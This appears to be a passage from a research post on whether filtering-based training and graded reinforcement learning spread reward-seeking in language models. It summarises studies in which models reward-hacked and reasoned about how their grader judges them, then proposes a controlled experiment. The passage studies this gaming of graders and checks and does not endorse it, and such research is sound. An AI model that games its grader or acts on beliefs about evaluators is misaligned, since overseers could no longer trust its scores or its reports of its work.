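The developers fitted one learning constant on a single run. A related equation for the reward itself then predicted the gains of individual reward components across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79. The approach also predicted how far changes to the reward function would suppress misbehaviour.

Under this equation, a rare behaviour spreads very slowly at first. With a constant gap, a behaviour that begins in 0.01% of outputs takes about 93 times as long to reach half of outputs as one that begins in 1%. Under a filter with exact learning, the log-odds rise by the same amount each round however rare the behaviour is. With the earlier pass rates of 80% and 50%, the behaviour reaches half of outputs in 20 rounds from 0.01% and in 10 rounds from 1%.

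That would make filters better at spreading a rare aim, but only if fine-tuning continues until the model reproduces the survivors' proportions, including the rare ones. The first fine-tuning step on the survivors has the same weakness as REINFORCE, and real fine-tuning stops well short of matching those proportions. The behaviour also has to be in the sample, and a behaviour with a frequency of 0.01% appears on average once in 10,000 outputs.

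### Fifteen rounds of best-of-five

The most direct evidence on filtering comes from Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, who in 2024 trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations old, with 15 rounds of best-of-5 expert iteration. The training tasks let the model score well in ways the designers hadn't intended. When they tested the model on different tasks, reward hacking rose 2.6-fold, and the model reasoned more about how it would be judged.

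With fixed scores and exact learning, the 15 rounds of best-of-5 selection would match a single round of best-of-5¹⁵, which picks from about 30 billion samples. Actual fine-tuning changes a model much less.

The rise on held-out tasks shows that the model learned something more general than the specific flaws it had trained on. We would expect the added reasoning about judgement if thoughts about the grader helped outputs get selected and fine-tuning then taught the model to repeat those thoughts. This is evidence against the view that filtering can only instil task-specific habits.

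Transfer to new tasks is weaker evidence that the model acquired an aim, because a general habit of agreeing with whoever seems to be reading would also transfer, as would a false belief that the developers wanted such answers. A model that seeks a high score and one that seeks to pass the filter would also behave alike here, since best-of-5 keeps the output with the highest score. Researchers could try to separate these explanations with contrastive beliefs or honest tests.

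The experiment also selected outputs by how they scored relative to each other, which can favour a hack in every round. A threshold that honest outputs already met would not favour the hack, so we can't assume that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' result holds for filters in general.

### Beliefs about graders during reinforcement learning

Research on reinforcement learning has since come closer to measuring aims. Højmark and colleagues suspected that training on outcomes is the main cause of reward-seeking, because working out what the grader rewards is a reliable strategy under almost any reward function. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they tested this on four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at successive points in one reinforcement-learning run, which trained capabilities and included no safety training. Earlier work had found that reasoning about graders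 became more common over the same run.

The team measured the grader gap for each version by the method described earlier. Later versions sided more with the grader.

This is better evidence of an aim than a rise in hacking, because the tasks stay the same and only the beliefs change. A stylistic habit wouldn't follow the grader's preference when the documents reverse it. The trend could still have another cause, since a more capable version might absorb the documents better or apply them more consistently. That would make any existing preference for the grader show up more strongly without strengthening the underlying motive. Control documents about a party unrelated to training would help to measure this effect. The four versions also come from a single run, so they don't show how much the result would vary between runs.

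vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, independently applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning on checkable problems. The o3 result didn't replicate. Olmo 3 may have had too little reinforcement learning, or too little variety in it, for reward-seeking to spread, which would fit the toy models. It may also be less able to act on beliefs from synthetic documents. One negative result on a different model doesn't contradict the o3 finding, but it is evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking.

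Neither study measured how far the model's aims reached beyond the current task. An aim may also apply only in some settings. Mallen cites a model from Anthropic researchers that cared about reward hacking when it was coding but behaved as intended in ordinary chat. Testing that model only on coding would make its motive seem more general than it was, and testing it only in chat would miss the motive.

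### The comparison that would settle the difference

Comparing GPT-3.5 Turbo with o3 can't show whether a filter and a graded reward produce different aims, because the two studies differ in model, tasks, grader, amount of training and method of measurement. Xiong and colleagues came closer by training the same models with RAFT and GRPO on the same mathematics problems, with the same answer check. They measured accuracy, variety and distance from the starting model, but not whether the models had come to reason about their grader or act on beliefs about it.

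A direct experiment would train copies of one open model, varying only how scores are turned into updates. All the copies would get the same prompts, grader and number of samples per prompt. The grader would return a score between 0 and 1 and have a few known flaws, so that a model would gain an advantage by understanding it.

1. The first group of copies would train on pooled survivors of a fixed threshold.
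2. The second would train on the winners of best-of-8.
3. The third would use REINFORCE on the full score, with no baseline.
4. The fourth would use GRPO on the full score.

Comparing the first and third groups would show what a cut-off changes, since neither uses penalties. Comparing the third and fourth would show the effect of negative weights. Every group should draw fresh outputs at the same intervals, because otherwise the effect of sampling more often could look like a difference between the methods. The researchers would also need to compare copies both at equal KL divergence from the starting model and at equal average score, since matching one doesn't match the other.

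The toy models suggest also varying the number of task types, from one to perhaps 64, with total training held constant, and the starting share of outputs that reason about the grader. Researchers could set that share by fine-tuning on a known mixture, as *Physics of RL* proposes. The models predict that reward-seeking becomes more common as either quantity rises. They also predict that it stops growing once nearly all outputs pass if the filter is a threshold, but continues to grow under best-of-8.

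For the measurements, the researchers could use contrastive beliefs, with one pair of document sets that puts the grader in conflict with the user and another that puts the grader in conflict with the filter. They would add honest tests and count hacks on held-out tasks. For some copies, they should remove the written reasoning from the training text to test whether the aim spreads mainly through the reasoning or also through the answers.

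The main obstacle is the amount of compute required. Chance events early in training can determine which motive takes over, so a single run per group would be weak evidence. If reward-seeking took over in 30% of runs under one method and 60% under another, detecting the difference with 80% power at the 5% significance level would take about 40 runs per group. Four groups would need 160 runs, even without varying the tasks or the starting share. That is feasible for a model with a few billion parameters but not for one the size of o3.
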